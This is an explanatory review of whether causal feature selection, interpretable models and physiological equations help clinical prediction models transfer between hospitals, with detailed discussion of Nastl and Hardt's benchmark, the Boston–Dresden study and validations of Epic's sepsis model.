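Nastl and Hardt labelled an input *causal* only if it almost certainly influences the outcome and it is hard to argue that the outcome influences the input. A larger *arguably causal* set adds inputs whose influence is plausible but uncertain, and inputs that may both influence the outcome and be influenced by it. They applied the same strict standard to anti-causal inputs, with the direction reversed. They drew on published research, government sources and advice from a doctor to make these judgements.

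Four of the 25 inputs in the diabetes task count as causal: sex, education, marital status and past smoking. This strict set omits obesity, one of the best-known risk factors for diabetes, along with diet, exercise and current smoking. These are classed as only arguably causal, because people often change their habits after a diagnosis and insulin treatment can make them gain weight. The six anti-causal inputs include high blood pressure, high cholesterol and health insurance, which people with diabetes have more reason to buy.

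| Task | All inputs | Arguably causal | Causal | Anti-causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25 | 17 | 4 | 6 |
| High blood pressure | 18 | 14 | 5 | 2 |
| Death in hospital | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 | – |
| Length of stay in intensive care | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 | – |
| Hospital readmission | 46 | 42 | 5 | – |
| Sepsis | 40 | 39 | 5 | – |
| Childhood lead exposure | 7 | 6 | 5 | – |
| Use of health care | 218 | 129 | 20 | – |
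| Public health insurance | 19 | 16 | 8 | – |
| Food stamps | 28 | 25 | 12 | – |
| Income | 23 | 15 | 4 | 3 |
| Unemployment | 26 | 21 | 11 | 3 |
| Poverty | 54 | 43 | 15 | 6 |
| Voting | 54 | 36 | 8 | – |
| College Scorecard | 118 | 34 | 11 | – |
| ASSISTments (online exercises) | 15 | 13 | 9 | – |

### Training and selecting the models

For each set of inputs, Nastl and Hardt trained tree ensembles such as XGBoost, several kinds of neural network, and methods designed to withstand distribution shift. On the eight tasks with at least two usable training domains, they also ran methods that compare domains, including invariant risk minimisation (IRM) and four others with a causal motivation. They therefore used 23 methods on these eight tasks and 12 on the other eight. They ran each method 50 times with different settings and kept the version with the highest accuracy on validation data from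 the training domain. In total, they trained about 42,000 models for the main comparison.

Among the selected models, Nastl and Hardt kept those that no other model with the same inputs beat in both the training domain and the new one. They dropped any model that was less accurate in the training domain than a rule that always predicts the most common outcome. The best reported accuracy in a new domain is therefore chosen from up to 23 methods after seeing the test results, so it is probably somewhat optimistic. All the input sets went through the same procedure, so the selection shouldn't greatly favor any of them.

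### Results on the 16 tasks

Models with all the inputs had the highest accuracy in both the training domain and the new domain on all 16 tasks, within the margin of error. The arguably causal sets also did at least as well as the strict causal sets on every task. Nastl and Hardt present the accuracies as graphs. These are the approximate ranges for four health tasks, covering the three main input sets and the constant rule:

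| Task | Training domain | New domain |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 87.2–87.8% | 82.5–83.5% |
| Death in hospital | 90–96% | 87–89% |
| Sepsis | 98.7–98.8% | 92.4–92.8% |
| Length of stay in intensive care | 60–70% | 55–65% |

Using all the inputs gave the highest accuracy in each range. But for diabetes and sepsis, the best model was at most about one percentage point more accurate than the constant rule. These outcomes are uncommon, so a model can be right most of the time by predicting that nobody has them. Balanced accuracy, which is more informative here, reached only about 55% for diabetes in the new domain, compared with 50% for the constant rule. Nastl and Hardt report that their conclusions also hold for balanced accuracy.

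Causal inputs did not reduce the shift gap either. In seven tasks, accuracy fell significantly less with all inputs than with the causal set. Accuracy fell less with the causal set only for death in hospital, where the models using that set predicted that every patient would survive. In 15 tasks, the gaps for all inputs and arguably causal inputs were indistinguishable.

In the diabetes task, even the constant rule loses four to five percentage points, because diabetes is more common in the new domain. The trained models lose about the same amount, so most of their loss may reflect the higher rate of diabetes.

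Five tasks had anti-causal inputs. Models using only these inputs did no better than the constant rule in the training domain, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new domain. But adding the anti-causal inputs to the causal ones improved accuracy in the new domain in all five tasks. One likely reason is that a single anti-causal input seldom raises the estimated risk above 50%. Most people with high blood pressure don't have diabetes, so a model given only blood pressure will still predict that they don't have it. When the model also has other inputs, high blood pressure can change the prediction.

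In the eight tasks where IRM and the other causal methods could run, they never outperformed ordinary models given arguably causal features. Nastl and Hardt suggest that these methods may have found features similar to those selected as arguably causal, or may have learned little useful for prediction.

Algorithms that infer causes from data did no better. Invariant causal prediction returned causes for only one of six tasks. Of two older algorithms, PC returned causes for four of 14 tasks and FCI for one. For diabetes, both returned high blood pressure as the only cause, although medical research suggests that diabetes influences blood pressure rather than the reverse.

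In four of the six tasks, invariant causal prediction failed because it found no set of inputs with a stable relation to the outcome. This suggests that the theory's assumptions did not hold in these data. However, some datasets contain more than 100,000 records, so the method's test for stability may have detected differences too small to affect predictions much.

### How much information the causal sets lost

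The five causal inputs for death in hospital are age, sex, ethnicity, height and weight. The full set has 7,491 inputs. Without blood pressure, oxygen level or laboratory results, the causal set contains almost no information about how ill the patient is. In seven of the 16 tasks, models with the causal set did little more than predict the most common outcome. Such results show that five weak predictors are not enough, but they provide little evidence about whether causal relations are more stable than others.

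The arguably causal sets offer a better test because they contain much more information. For death in hospital, this set has 1,445 inputs, including vital signs that an intensive care doctor helped to choose. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, in *When Shifts Happen*, compare the three kinds of input set and give average figures that show how much the larger causal set recovers. These are accuracies in new domains:

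| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Group DRO, which concentrates on the worst group | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| IRM | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |

With XGBoost, the strict causal set was 7.1 points less accurate than the full set, and the arguably causal set recovered 6.8 of those points. The shift gap was −8.1 points for the arguably causal set, compared with −8.2 for the full set and −11.3 for the strict causal set. For the neural network and Group DRO, the arguably causal set was slightly more accurate than the full set. Most of the strict sets' disadvantage therefore seems to come from lost information. Even with that information restored, selecting causal features gave at most a small advantage, and the most accurate model overall used all the features.

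Nastl and Hardt checked whether a few misclassified inputs could explain their results. Removing any one causal input did not make the remaining causal inputs predict better than the full set, except in ASSISTments. Adding any one excluded input to the arguably causal set left accuracy in the new domain similar or improved it. They also tried 500 random subsets of the inputs in each of 14 tasks, and again found subsets that did significantly better than the full set only in ASSISTments. These checks make one or two misclassified inputs an unlikely explanation, but they cannot rule out a systematic problem, such as an important cause that nobody recorded. For tasks with many inputs, 500 subsets are also a tiny fraction of those possible.

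The ASSISTments task is to predict whether a student will answer an exercise correctly at a school that is not in the training data. Every subset of inputs that beat the full set left out the skill being tested, such as rounding numbers. This was the only input worth removing, even though the skill clearly affects whether a student succeeds. The mix of skills tested differs greatly between schools, and a model may have learned little about skills that were rare in its training schools.

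In the sepsis task, the hospital was the only input outside the arguably causal set, and removing it significantly reduced accuracy in the new domain. Nastl and Hardt suggest that hospitals serve populations with different risks. The domains differ by length of stay, so the same hospitals can appear in training and testing, and what a model learned about each hospital remains useful. For a hospital not in the data, this input could be useless or misleading, as it was in the pneumonia study.

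### Whether the causal relations were stable

Machlanski and colleagues examined the three datasets in which models with all the inputs had the largest advantage: income, public health insurance and voting. Using graphs from the original study, they looked at how much the relation between each input and the outcome changed across domains. Some of the largest changes involved inputs labelled causal, such as race and place of birth in the income task. Many non-causal inputs had an almost constant relation to the outcome. Under these conditions, a model with all the inputs should do better than one with only the causal inputs.

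Machlanski and colleagues conclude that some causal labels were wrong or that hidden variables influenced both the inputs and the outcome. They also criticise the original study for not checking that the inputs were stable before treating them as causal. That check needs data from several domains, which a hospital with only its own records lacks. If researchers removed the causal label from any input that proved unstable in the test domain, the claim that causal inputs are stable would be impossible to disprove.

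The graphs are weaker evidence of mislabelling than they appear, because under the theory, a cause's relation to the outcome should be stable only when the model includes all the direct causes. Place of birth can have a different relation to income in New England simply because people there who were born in a given country have different levels of education from those who live elsewhere. In the health insurance task, the domains separate people with and without disabilities. Some of the inputs whose relation to the outcome changes a lot record difficulty seeing or remembering. These inputs help define the domains, so the change isn't surprising.

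Hidden variables are the main explanation in Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*. Their argument also explains why an input that is neither a cause nor an effect of the outcome can improve predictions in a new place. Suppose that

$$x=u+v,\qquad y=x-2u+e,\qquad w=u+\eta$$

where y is the outcome, x is a measured cause, u is a hidden variable such as local poverty, and w is a recorded sign of u that has no effect on y. In training, u has mean 0 and variance 4. The independent noise terms v and e have variance 1, and η has variance 0.25.

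The true effect of x is 1, but a regression on x alone gives it a coefficient of −0.6, because high values of x usually come with high values of u. The regression on both inputs predicts 0.62x − 1.52w. If the mean of u rises to 4 in a new place, the mean squared errors are:

| Inputs | Training | New place |
|---|---|---|
| x only | 4.20 | 6.76 |
| x and w | 1.76 | 1.91 |

A rule that kept only causes would drop w and make the predictions much worse in both places. The advantage of keeping w depends on it remaining a good sign of u. If another place recorded w differently, w could become a spurious correlation there.

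### What the result refutes

Nastl and Hardt do not claim to have disproved the theory, and their own simulations agree with it, since causal inputs predicted best only after a large shift. They argue that ordinary tabular data seldom satisfies the theory's assumptions, and that advocates of causal methods now have to produce real datasets on which those methods succeed. Machlanski and colleagues also think the assumptions failed, so the two groups disagree mainly about what to do next. Nastl and Hardt recommend training the best possible model on all the inputs, while Machlanski and colleagues want researchers to investigate which relations are likely to change.

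It is reasonable to expect anyone who advises a hospital to discard predictive inputs to show that doing so helps, because the model loses accuracy immediately and the benefit is uncertain. The case for keeping every input is weaker when there is a specific reason to expect a correlation to disappear. The 16 tasks were not built around known shortcuts that fail in the new domain, so we can't use them to determine which model is safer in that situation.

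The study refutes the feature-selection rule that a model will generalise better if it uses only the causes of the outcome. It doesn't test mechanistic models, because the trees and neural networks had to learn the shape of every relation from the data, whichever features they received. It also doesn't test whether a readable model helps people find shortcuts.

### Later tests, mainly in hospitals

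Further clinical evidence gives little support for restricting models to causal features. *REACT-LLM* (2025) tested six language models on predicting patients' outcomes, using three sets of features that causal discovery algorithms chose. The selected features often made predictions worse and gave no consistent benefit. The paper suggests that the algorithms' assumptions, such as the absence of hidden common causes, often fail in clinical data. The results show the same loss of useful non-causal features, though the study did not test transfer to another hospital.

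*Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (2025) reports more favorable results for cDEEP, a network that uses only inputs identified as causal. The researchers trained it on patients aged 75 or under and tested it on older ones, then trained it on patients admitted before 2014 and tested it on later admissions. They report high accuracy for the older patients. They also acknowledge that non-causal inputs may contain information the causal ones lack, and that comparisons with methods using those inputs may be unfair. High accuracy alone therefore doesn't show that dropping the other inputs helped.

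Nastl and Hardt point to a clinical example that may be more promising. Bret Nestor and colleagues trained models on intensive care records from 2001 and 2002 and tested them on later years. When the hospital changed its information system in 2008, models that used the raw measurements became much less accurate. Performance remained stable when experts had first grouped different measurements of the same bodily quantity. The experts grouped the measurements by what they meant, without having to decide which quantities caused death.

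Outside medicine, *CAFE* (2026) uses an estimated causal structure to guide the construction of new inputs, but does not strictly exclude non-causal ones. On American census data, its models kept between 91.4% and 95.2% of their original performance when applied to Texas or Ohio instead of California, or to 2018 instead of 2014. A rival method that built inputs from correlations did worse than the raw inputs in two of the three shifts. In artificial tests, *CAFE* lost about a quarter to a third as much performance as its strongest rivals, but those tests deliberately left the causal mechanism unchanged, as the theory requires.

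Causal knowledge may also be more useful alongside a few labelled cases from the new population. In *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) consider a model of skin cancer with known causes and two groups of symptoms. One group changes with skin tone, while the other may or may not change between populations. They train one candidate on the causes alone, which is the cautious choice, and another on the causes plus the possibly stable symptoms. They then use cases from the new population to choose between the two.

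For linear regression, they calculate how many such cases this requires. If M is the number of candidates, n is the number of labelled cases and Δ is the smallest difference in error between the best candidate and the others, their procedure can exploit the best one when Δ is at least of the order

$$\frac{\log M}{n}$$

This also assumes plenty of training data and a limited change in the inputs. If Δ is smaller, no procedure can reliably exploit the better candidate, so halving Δ doubles the number of cases needed. Large changes in the mechanisms produce large differences between candidates, so causal knowledge helps most after a large shift.

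*Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (Londschien, Burger and colleagues, 2025) has the strongest clinical result in favor of causal ideas. It uses data from 400,000 patients in nine intensive care databases on three continents to predict circulatory failure, kidney failure and two related blood measurements. The main tests use three unusual databases only as new domains, including one of children in China and one of patients with suspected infections.

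Londschien and colleagues applied the anchor regression penalty on differences between hospitals to linear regression and to tree ensembles. Their methods do not sort the inputs into causes and non-causes, so drugs that raise blood pressure, for example, can remain in the model even though doctors give them to the sickest patients and treatment policies vary. The penalty improved predictions outside the training domains, especially in the databases that differed most from the training data.

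They also examined when data from other hospitals help. When a hospital has very few local patients, using the external model unchanged works best. When it has more, refitting that model to its own patients works best. Once it has enough local data, the external data add nothing, and a model trained only on its own patients is best.

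## Moving transparent models between hospitals

Selecting causal features limits which inputs a model can use. Logistic regression and generalised additive models instead limit how the model combines its inputs. Each input adds to the prediction separately, so a person can read its effect. In a comparison, models of this kind lost less accuracy than flexible ones when they moved between hospitals in Boston and Dresden. But a simple form is not enough to make a model transfer. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted a logistic regression that predicts sepsis, and it did badly in several external validations.

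### Six models in Boston and Dresden

*Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare* (Bohlen, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026) uses intensive care records from two hospitals. The data include 94,458 records from a Boston medical centre, drawn from the public database MIMIC-IV, and records of 25,062 patients from the surgical and anaesthetic units of the university hospital in Dresden.

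The models used data from the first 24 hours of a patient's stay to predict whether the patient would die in intensive care and whether the stay would last at least seven days. They used data from the last 24 hours to predict whether the patient would return within 72 hours of leaving.

All the models used the same 28 inputs, such as age, heart rate and routine blood tests. The team compared two simple models (logistic regression and a decision tree), two generalised additive models, and two flexible models (the tree ensemble XGBoost and a neural network). One of the additive models was the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), which builds each input's curve from many small trees. The team chose each model's settings using only data from the hospital where it was trained.

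The table shows how many points AUROC fell when a model moved to the other hospital. One point is 0.01 on the scale from 0 to 1.

| Outcome | Direction | Smallest loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | Dresden to Boston | 6.45 (logistic regression) | 11.5 (neural network) |
| Death | Boston to Dresden | 6.14 (logistic regression) | 10.15 (neural network) |
| Long stay | Dresden to Boston | 0.8 (logistic regression) | 8.93 (neural network) |
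| Long stay | Boston to Dresden | 15.03 (logistic regression) | 20.1 (XGBoost) |
| Readmission | Dresden to Boston | 1.15 (decision tree) | 9.56 (neural network) |
| Readmission | Boston to Dresden | 4.26 (logistic regression) | 9.17 (XGBoost) |

A flexible model had the largest loss in all six transfers. The paper states that this was always the neural network, but its figures show XGBoost losing slightly more in two transfers.

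The models ranked slightly differently by accuracy in the new hospital. For death, the EBM was the most accurate imported model in both directions, although logistic regression lost fewer points. For long stays, logistic regression was the most accurate in both directions. For readmission, the EBM was the most accurate in one direction and logistic regression in the other, so neither XGBoost nor the neural network came first for any outcome.

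The EBM was only slightly less accurate than XGBoost when tested in the hospital where it was trained. In Dresden, it scored 89.27 for predicting death, compared with 89.73 for XGBoost, and in Boston it scored 87.62, compared with 88.53. This is the clearest result in favor of interpretable models, because the EBM nearly matched the flexible model in the original hospital and outperformed it in the new one.

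### Reading the losses for long stays

Logistic regression lost only 0.8 points on long stays when it was moved from Dresden to Boston, but it still scored at least 5.5 points below XGBoost trained in Boston. Long stays were easier to predict in Boston, where the best local model, XGBoost, scored 78.39, compared with 73.72 for the best local model in Dresden. Logistic regression therefore scored at most 73.72 in Dresden and, after the 0.8-point loss, at most 72.9 in Boston.

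In the opposite direction, from Boston to Dresden, the same difference in difficulty makes the losses look worse. The best local model in Dresden scored 4.7 points lower than the best one in Boston, so some of the 15 to 20 points would probably have been lost whatever the model had learned. But the difference in difficulty doesn't explain most of the loss. XGBoost fell from 78.39 to about 58.3, where 50 is chance. Logistic regression did better, but it scored at most 63.4, about ten points below an EBM trained in Dresden.

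Bohlen and colleagues suggest that predictions of length of stay transfer badly because hospitals have different policies and doctors judge differently when a patient can leave. If so, length of stay is determined differently in each hospital, and no choice of model form would remove the loss in performance.

### Two hospitals and 25 evaluations

The team reports that the simpler models' advantage is statistically significant. For each model and direction, it trained five versions on overlapping groups of patients and tested each version on the same five test sets, which gave 25 results. It then ranked the six models on each result and compared their average ranks with a standard procedure, the Nemenyi test. For six models and N independent results, two average ranks differ significantly at the 5% level if the gap between them is at least

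$$2.85\sqrt{\frac{7}{N}}$$

With N = 25, the gap in average rank must be at least about 1.5. For death, logistic regression had an average rank by loss of 1.5 and the neural network had 5.3, so the gap of 3.8 is well above the threshold.

But the 25 results aren't independent, because the versions share most of their training patients and all their test patients. The test shows that the ranking is repeatable for these two hospitals. For conclusions about other hospitals, there are only two transfers per outcome. With N = 2 the required gap in rank is 5.3, but the ranks of six models can't differ by more than 5, so no result could have been significant.

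A different pair of hospitals could easily give a different result. Bohlen and colleagues mention a hepatitis B model that transferred between Nigerian hospitals but failed on Australian patients. The consistent pattern across three outcomes and both directions of transfer is still some evidence, but all six comparisons depend on the local habits of the same two hospitals.

### Simple form and medical theory

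This study can't show whether medical theory makes a model transfer better, because every model received the same theory. Before training, the team removed admission reasons, drugs and treatment choices, reasoning that these vary between hospitals. The earlier worked example left out the number of blood tests for the same reason. XGBoost and the neural network benefited from the team's selection as much as logistic regression did.

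After that, the models learned from the data alone. None contained physiological equations or rules about whether an input should raise or lower the risk. The study therefore compares simple and complex model forms while holding theory constant. To measure the effect of theory, the team would need to put the treatment inputs back and see whether each model's loss increased, or add known physiological relations to some of the models. Bohlen and colleagues propose adding these relations in future work.

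It is also unclear why the flexible models lost more performance. In plots of each input's effect, logistic regression, the EBM and XGBoost mostly agreed on the direction, even for inputs such as albumin whose relation to death reversed between the hospitals. The team concludes that these visible effects do not fully explain the larger losses and suggests that complex models also use subtle patterns specific to one dataset, though it did not identify any.

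Missing data could be one source. Lactate was missing for 40% of the Boston patients but only 0.3% of those in Dresden, while respiratory rate was missing for 42% in Dresden and 0.2% in Boston. The team filled each gap with values from similar patients, so a filled-in lactate summarizes the patient's other measurements. A flexible model can learn combinations of inputs that reflect how the gaps were filled, and these would change in the other hospital. An additive model is much less able to learn such combinations. This explanation is plausible but untested. If it is correct, the additive model's advantage would come from its restricted form and would not require any medical knowledge built into the model.

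### How many local patients make outside data unnecessary

A small hospital may have to choose between a model from elsewhere and a model trained on its own few patients. Bohlen and colleagues simulated this choice by training on between 250 and 16,000 Dresden patients, either alone or together with 55,832 from Boston. Adding the Boston patients improved predictions of death when there were few Dresden patients, but beyond a certain number of Dresden patients, the model trained on them alone did consistently better.

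| Model | Dresden patients at the break-even point | Expected deaths among them | Share of the combined data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 500 | about 29 | 0.9% |
| EBM | 1,250 | about 71 | 2.2% |
| XGBoost | 4,250 | about 242 | 7.1% |

The last two columns follow from the sample sizes and Dresden's death rate of 5.7%. About 29 deaths were enough for a logistic regression with 28 inputs to do better than one trained on more than 55,000 extra patients. Results were similar for the other two outcomes.

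The break-even points show when the Boston data stopped helping each model, not which model was best. As a rough guide, the team recommends logistic regression for 250 to 2,000 local patients and additive models for 500 to 3,000. It found XGBoost competitive only above about 4,500. XGBoost gained from outside data for longest, despite its larger losses, because it needs many cases to learn reliably. Imperfect data from another hospital are therefore better for it than too few local patients.

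The low figure for logistic regression may also reflect how the team combined the data. If 500 Dresden patients are mixed with 55,832 from Boston and all count equally, a single set of weights will mostly fit the Boston patients. A hospital could instead start from the Boston model and refit it to its own patients. In the nine-database study of anchor regression, refitting worked best for hospitals with an intermediate amount of local data. It would probably raise the break-even points, because the outside data would no longer outweigh the local data.

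The ranking may also be different for *foundation models*, which are trained on very large collections of tables or health records before a hospital adapts them to its own task. Bohlen and colleagues did not include one, so the advantage they found for simple models applies only to the comparisons they made. XGBoost was trained from scratch and needed thousands of patients. A foundation model might need far fewer, or it might carry over patterns specific to the hospitals in its original training data. A fair test would use the same 28 inputs and the same small samples from Dresden. Researchers would also have to check that the model had not already been trained on MIMIC-IV, which is public and widely used. Bohlen and colleagues expect transfer between hospitals to be a major challenge for models that combine images, notes and measurements over time.

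### Smaller transfers to the Boston database

Two other recent studies tested several kinds of model on MIMIC-IV after training them elsewhere. *Machine Learning–Augmented Traditional Analysis of Lactate vs Lactate-to-Albumin Ratio* (2026) used data from 3,637 patients with sepsis in eICU, a multicentre database, to build models that predict death, then tested them on 3,300 patients from Boston. *A machine learning model for prediction of cardiac arrest-associated acute kidney injury* (2026) tested its models on 719 Boston patients. The table gives the models' AUROC on the Boston patients.

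| Model | Death in intensive care within 28 days | Kidney injury after cardiac arrest |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.739 | 0.825 |
| Random forest | 0.725 | 0.765 |
| Boosted trees | 0.698 | 0.812 |
| Neural network | – | 0.679 |

Logistic regression again scored highest in both studies. In the kidney study, it led boosted trees by only 0.013, and the confidence intervals largely overlap (0.791 to 0.859 against 0.775 to 0.848). The models in the sepsis study had AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.74 on their original data and scored about as well in Boston, so there was hardly any loss that simplicity could have prevented. With a few thousand training patients, flexible models may have had too little data to show an advantage.

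At the chosen cut-off, the neural network in the kidney study correctly cleared 99% of the patients without kidney injury but detected only 12% of those with it. Logistic regression detected 68%. AUROC only partly reflects this failure because it measures how well a model ranks patients, which doesn't depend on the cut-off. A network that ranks patients somewhat worse can miss most patients with kidney injury if its cut-off doesn't suit the new hospital.

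### Predicted risks that are wrong in the new hospital

Bohlen and colleagues based their comparison on AUROC, which doesn't measure calibration. A hospital that assigns nurses or beds according to predicted risk needs well-calibrated risks as well as a good ranking.

*Perioperative nutrition-related laboratory profiles predict outcomes after digestive procedures* (2026) shows how much worse a model's predicted risks can be than its ranking of patients. When the researchers applied their model to 8,456 hospital admissions in MIMIC-IV, it had an AUROC of 0.676 for death within a year, which is modest but clearly better than chance. Actual deaths, however, were 1.79 times the number predicted. The calibration slope was 0.287 and should be 1, so the model exaggerated differences between patients on the log-odds scale by a factor of about 3.5.

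The imported model had a *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the actual outcome, of 0.277, where lower is better. About 45% of the admissions ended in death within a year, so giving every patient a risk of 45% would have scored 0.247. The model therefore scored worse than this uniform prediction, even though it ranked patients better than chance. Recalibrating it with Boston data improved the score to 0.227 and barely changed the ranking.

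Recalibrating a model requires local outcome data, but it involves estimating far fewer parameters than training a new one. A simple model may need recalibration as much as a complex one, because a hospital's average risk can change regardless of the model's form.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment improves survival. In 2018, Epic Systems, which supplies electronic records to American hospitals, released a model to predict sepsis. The first version was a logistic regression with a penalty that keeps its weights small. Its inputs included vital signs, laboratory results, existing illnesses and drugs. A person could read a model of this form, although this one was proprietary.

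In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63. The model flagged 18% of all hospitalised patients but missed 67% of those who developed sepsis. Doctors who responded to every high score would have had to assess 109 patients to find one who developed sepsis in the next four hours, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

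*Epic Sepsis Model Inpatient Predictive Analytic Tool* (Cull, Brevetta and Gerac, 2023) reached a much more favorable conclusion. In 11,512 hospital stays at a 746-bed trauma centre, the model had an AUROC of 0.834 and detected 86% of the patients with sepsis. After the hospital turned on the alerts, the death rate among patients with high scores who had not yet received suitable antibiotics fell from 24.3% to 15.9%. This was a before-and-after comparison at one hospital, so other changes in care may have contributed.

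The two studies measured different things, so the difference between 0.63 and 0.834 does not by itself show a large shift gap. Cull and colleagues identified sepsis from diagnosis codes, while Wong and colleagues used clinical criteria as well as codes and tested whether the model predicted onset. Epic disputed the Michigan study's conclusions. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a member of the research team said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition, based on billing codes, was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients.

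Timing alone can produce an even larger difference within one hospital. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) examined 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan. It used each patient's highest score up to a cutoff time and varied the cutoff.

| Scores included | AUROC |
|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
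| Before an order for blood cultures | 0.53 |
| Before any sign of treatment | 0.47 |

In 85% of the hospitalisations with sepsis, doctors ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the formal criteria. A model that takes drugs as inputs can then raise its score because a doctor already suspects sepsis. Some of the fall in AUROC may come from the model having fewer laboratory results at an earlier cut-off. But before doctors had acted, the model's AUROC was 0.47, no better than guessing.

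Antibiotic treatment is a shortcut similar to the chest tube in the X-ray example. Doctors in every hospital give antibiotics to patients they suspect of having sepsis, so the correlation holds in other hospitals. But it fails for patients who haven't been treated yet, whom the alert is meant to help. External validation would miss this problem if it counted every score until discharge, including those recorded after treatment began.

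*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that external validations of the model's first version gave values from 0.47 to 0.83. The lowest value matches the strictest test at Michigan, where the same model also scored 0.87 on the same patients. Much of the published range may therefore come from the choice of test rather than from differences between hospitals.

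### A more complex sepsis model

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model that uses boosted trees and can be fitted to each hospital's own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. The second version did better in every system, with AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first.

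| Health system | AUROC, second version | Score that detects 60% of cases | Alerts that are correct at that score |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

This is evidence against a general rule that simpler models are safer in new hospitals, but it doesn't show that boosted trees transfer better. The study tested the second version only after all four systems had fitted it to their own patients, while the first version had fixed weights. Wong and colleagues also defined sepsis by the Sepsis-3 criteria, which the second version is trained to predict. A fair comparison of the two model types would also refit the logistic regression in each system, using the same inputs and sepsis definition.

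Fitting the model locally did not remove the differences between hospitals. To detect 60% of cases, staff at Michigan would need to respond to scores of 14 or more, and staff at Emory to scores of 37 or more. The model also performed best where more cases began in the emergency department, possibly because infections that patients arrive with are easier to predict than those that develop during a long stay. A difference in AUROC between two hospitals can therefore come from differences in their patients, even when the model is working as intended.

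The second version appears to depend less on doctors' actions. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or cultures, AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on 198,494 visits to nine hospitals around Boston. Under Sepsis-3, excluding scores after orders for cultures or antibiotics made no difference, but this is weak evidence because the study already used cultures or antibiotics to define Sepsis-3 onset time, which left few later scores to exclude. Excluding scores after the first lactate order lowered AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75.

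Dutta and colleagues also measured how the definition of sepsis affects performance for the same model and patients. AUROC was 0.94 under the definition Medicare uses for hospital quality, 0.89 under Sepsis-3 and 0.85 under a definition for public health surveillance. This 0.09 range is larger than many of the differences between simple and complex models in the Boston–Dresden study. Two hospitals that label sepsis differently could therefore report a performance gap that looks like the effect of distribution shift, even if their patients and model were identical.

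### Changes over time

Treatments, patients and record systems also change gradually within a model's own hospital, which is often called *drift*. Fixed weights make a model easy to inspect, but they can't adjust to these changes. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version of Epic's model in August 2025, seven years after its release.

The results at Michigan don't show that this version became worse. Its AUROC there was 0.63 in 2018 and 2019. In the later four-system study, which included Michigan, its lowest AUROC was 0.65. The studies used different definitions of sepsis, so these figures can't rule out drift, but they suggest that the model's main problem was present from the start.

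Once staff see the alerts, the model can change the data used to judge it. An alert might prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics. The Sepsis-3 criteria count an infection as suspected only when a patient receives both, so the alert can help turn a borderline patient into a recorded case of sepsis. The model then appears more accurate because people acted on its alert. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this risk but found that sepsis rates after the hospital introduced the second version were consistent with earlier rates. The risk is the same for a logistic regression and a neural network because it comes from how people use the score.

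Dutta and colleagues avoided this problem by running the second version without showing its scores to doctors. They had trained it on records from January to May 2023 and tested it from March to August 2024. Weekly results showed no detectable drift, but the test lasted only five and a half months, and a stable period can't show how a model would respond to a sudden change.

The COVID-19 pandemic was such a change, and *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the number of alerts before and during it. Alert counts measure the burden on staff, but they don't show whether accuracy fell, because more alerts may mean that more patients are seriously ill. To detect drift, a hospital has to compare predictions with outcomes and check whether its inputs still mean the same thing. The expert groupings of measurements in the study by Nestor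 and colleagues kept that meaning constant, which a simple or readable formula doesn't do by itself.

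## Physiological equations combined with neural networks

The first version of Epic's sepsis model used medications as inputs, so its score could rise because a doctor had already begun treatment. Models that forecast blood glucose have a similar problem with insulin. People take insulin when they eat or when their glucose is high, so a flexible model can wrongly learn that insulin raises glucose. Physiological equations rule this out, but adding a neural network to them can bring the error back. Several training methods reduce the risk, though most of the evidence comes from simulated patients. In one comparison where all the models were taught the known effects of treatment during training, two neural networks without physiological equations ranked treatments better than two hybrid models did.

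### Two equations for glucose and insulin

Insulin moves glucose out of the blood. In type 1 diabetes the body makes little or none of it, so patients inject it or use a pump. The *minimal model*, which Richard Bergman and colleagues published in 1979, describes its effect with two equations:

$$\frac{dG}{dt}=-(p_1+X)\,G+p_1G_b,\qquad \frac{dX}{dt}=-p_2X+p_3(I-I_b)$$

G is the level of glucose in the blood, I is the level of insulin, and G_b and I_b are their baselines. X is *insulin action*, the effect of insulin on the body's tissues, which lags behind the insulin level.

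The right side of the glucose equation is −p₁(G − G_b) − XG. The first term returns glucose to its baseline even without extra insulin, and XG is the additional glucose that insulin removes. In the insulin-action equation, p₃(I − I_b) builds up insulin action while insulin is above its baseline, and −p₂X makes it fade. To include a meal, modellers add the rate at which glucose from food enters the blood.

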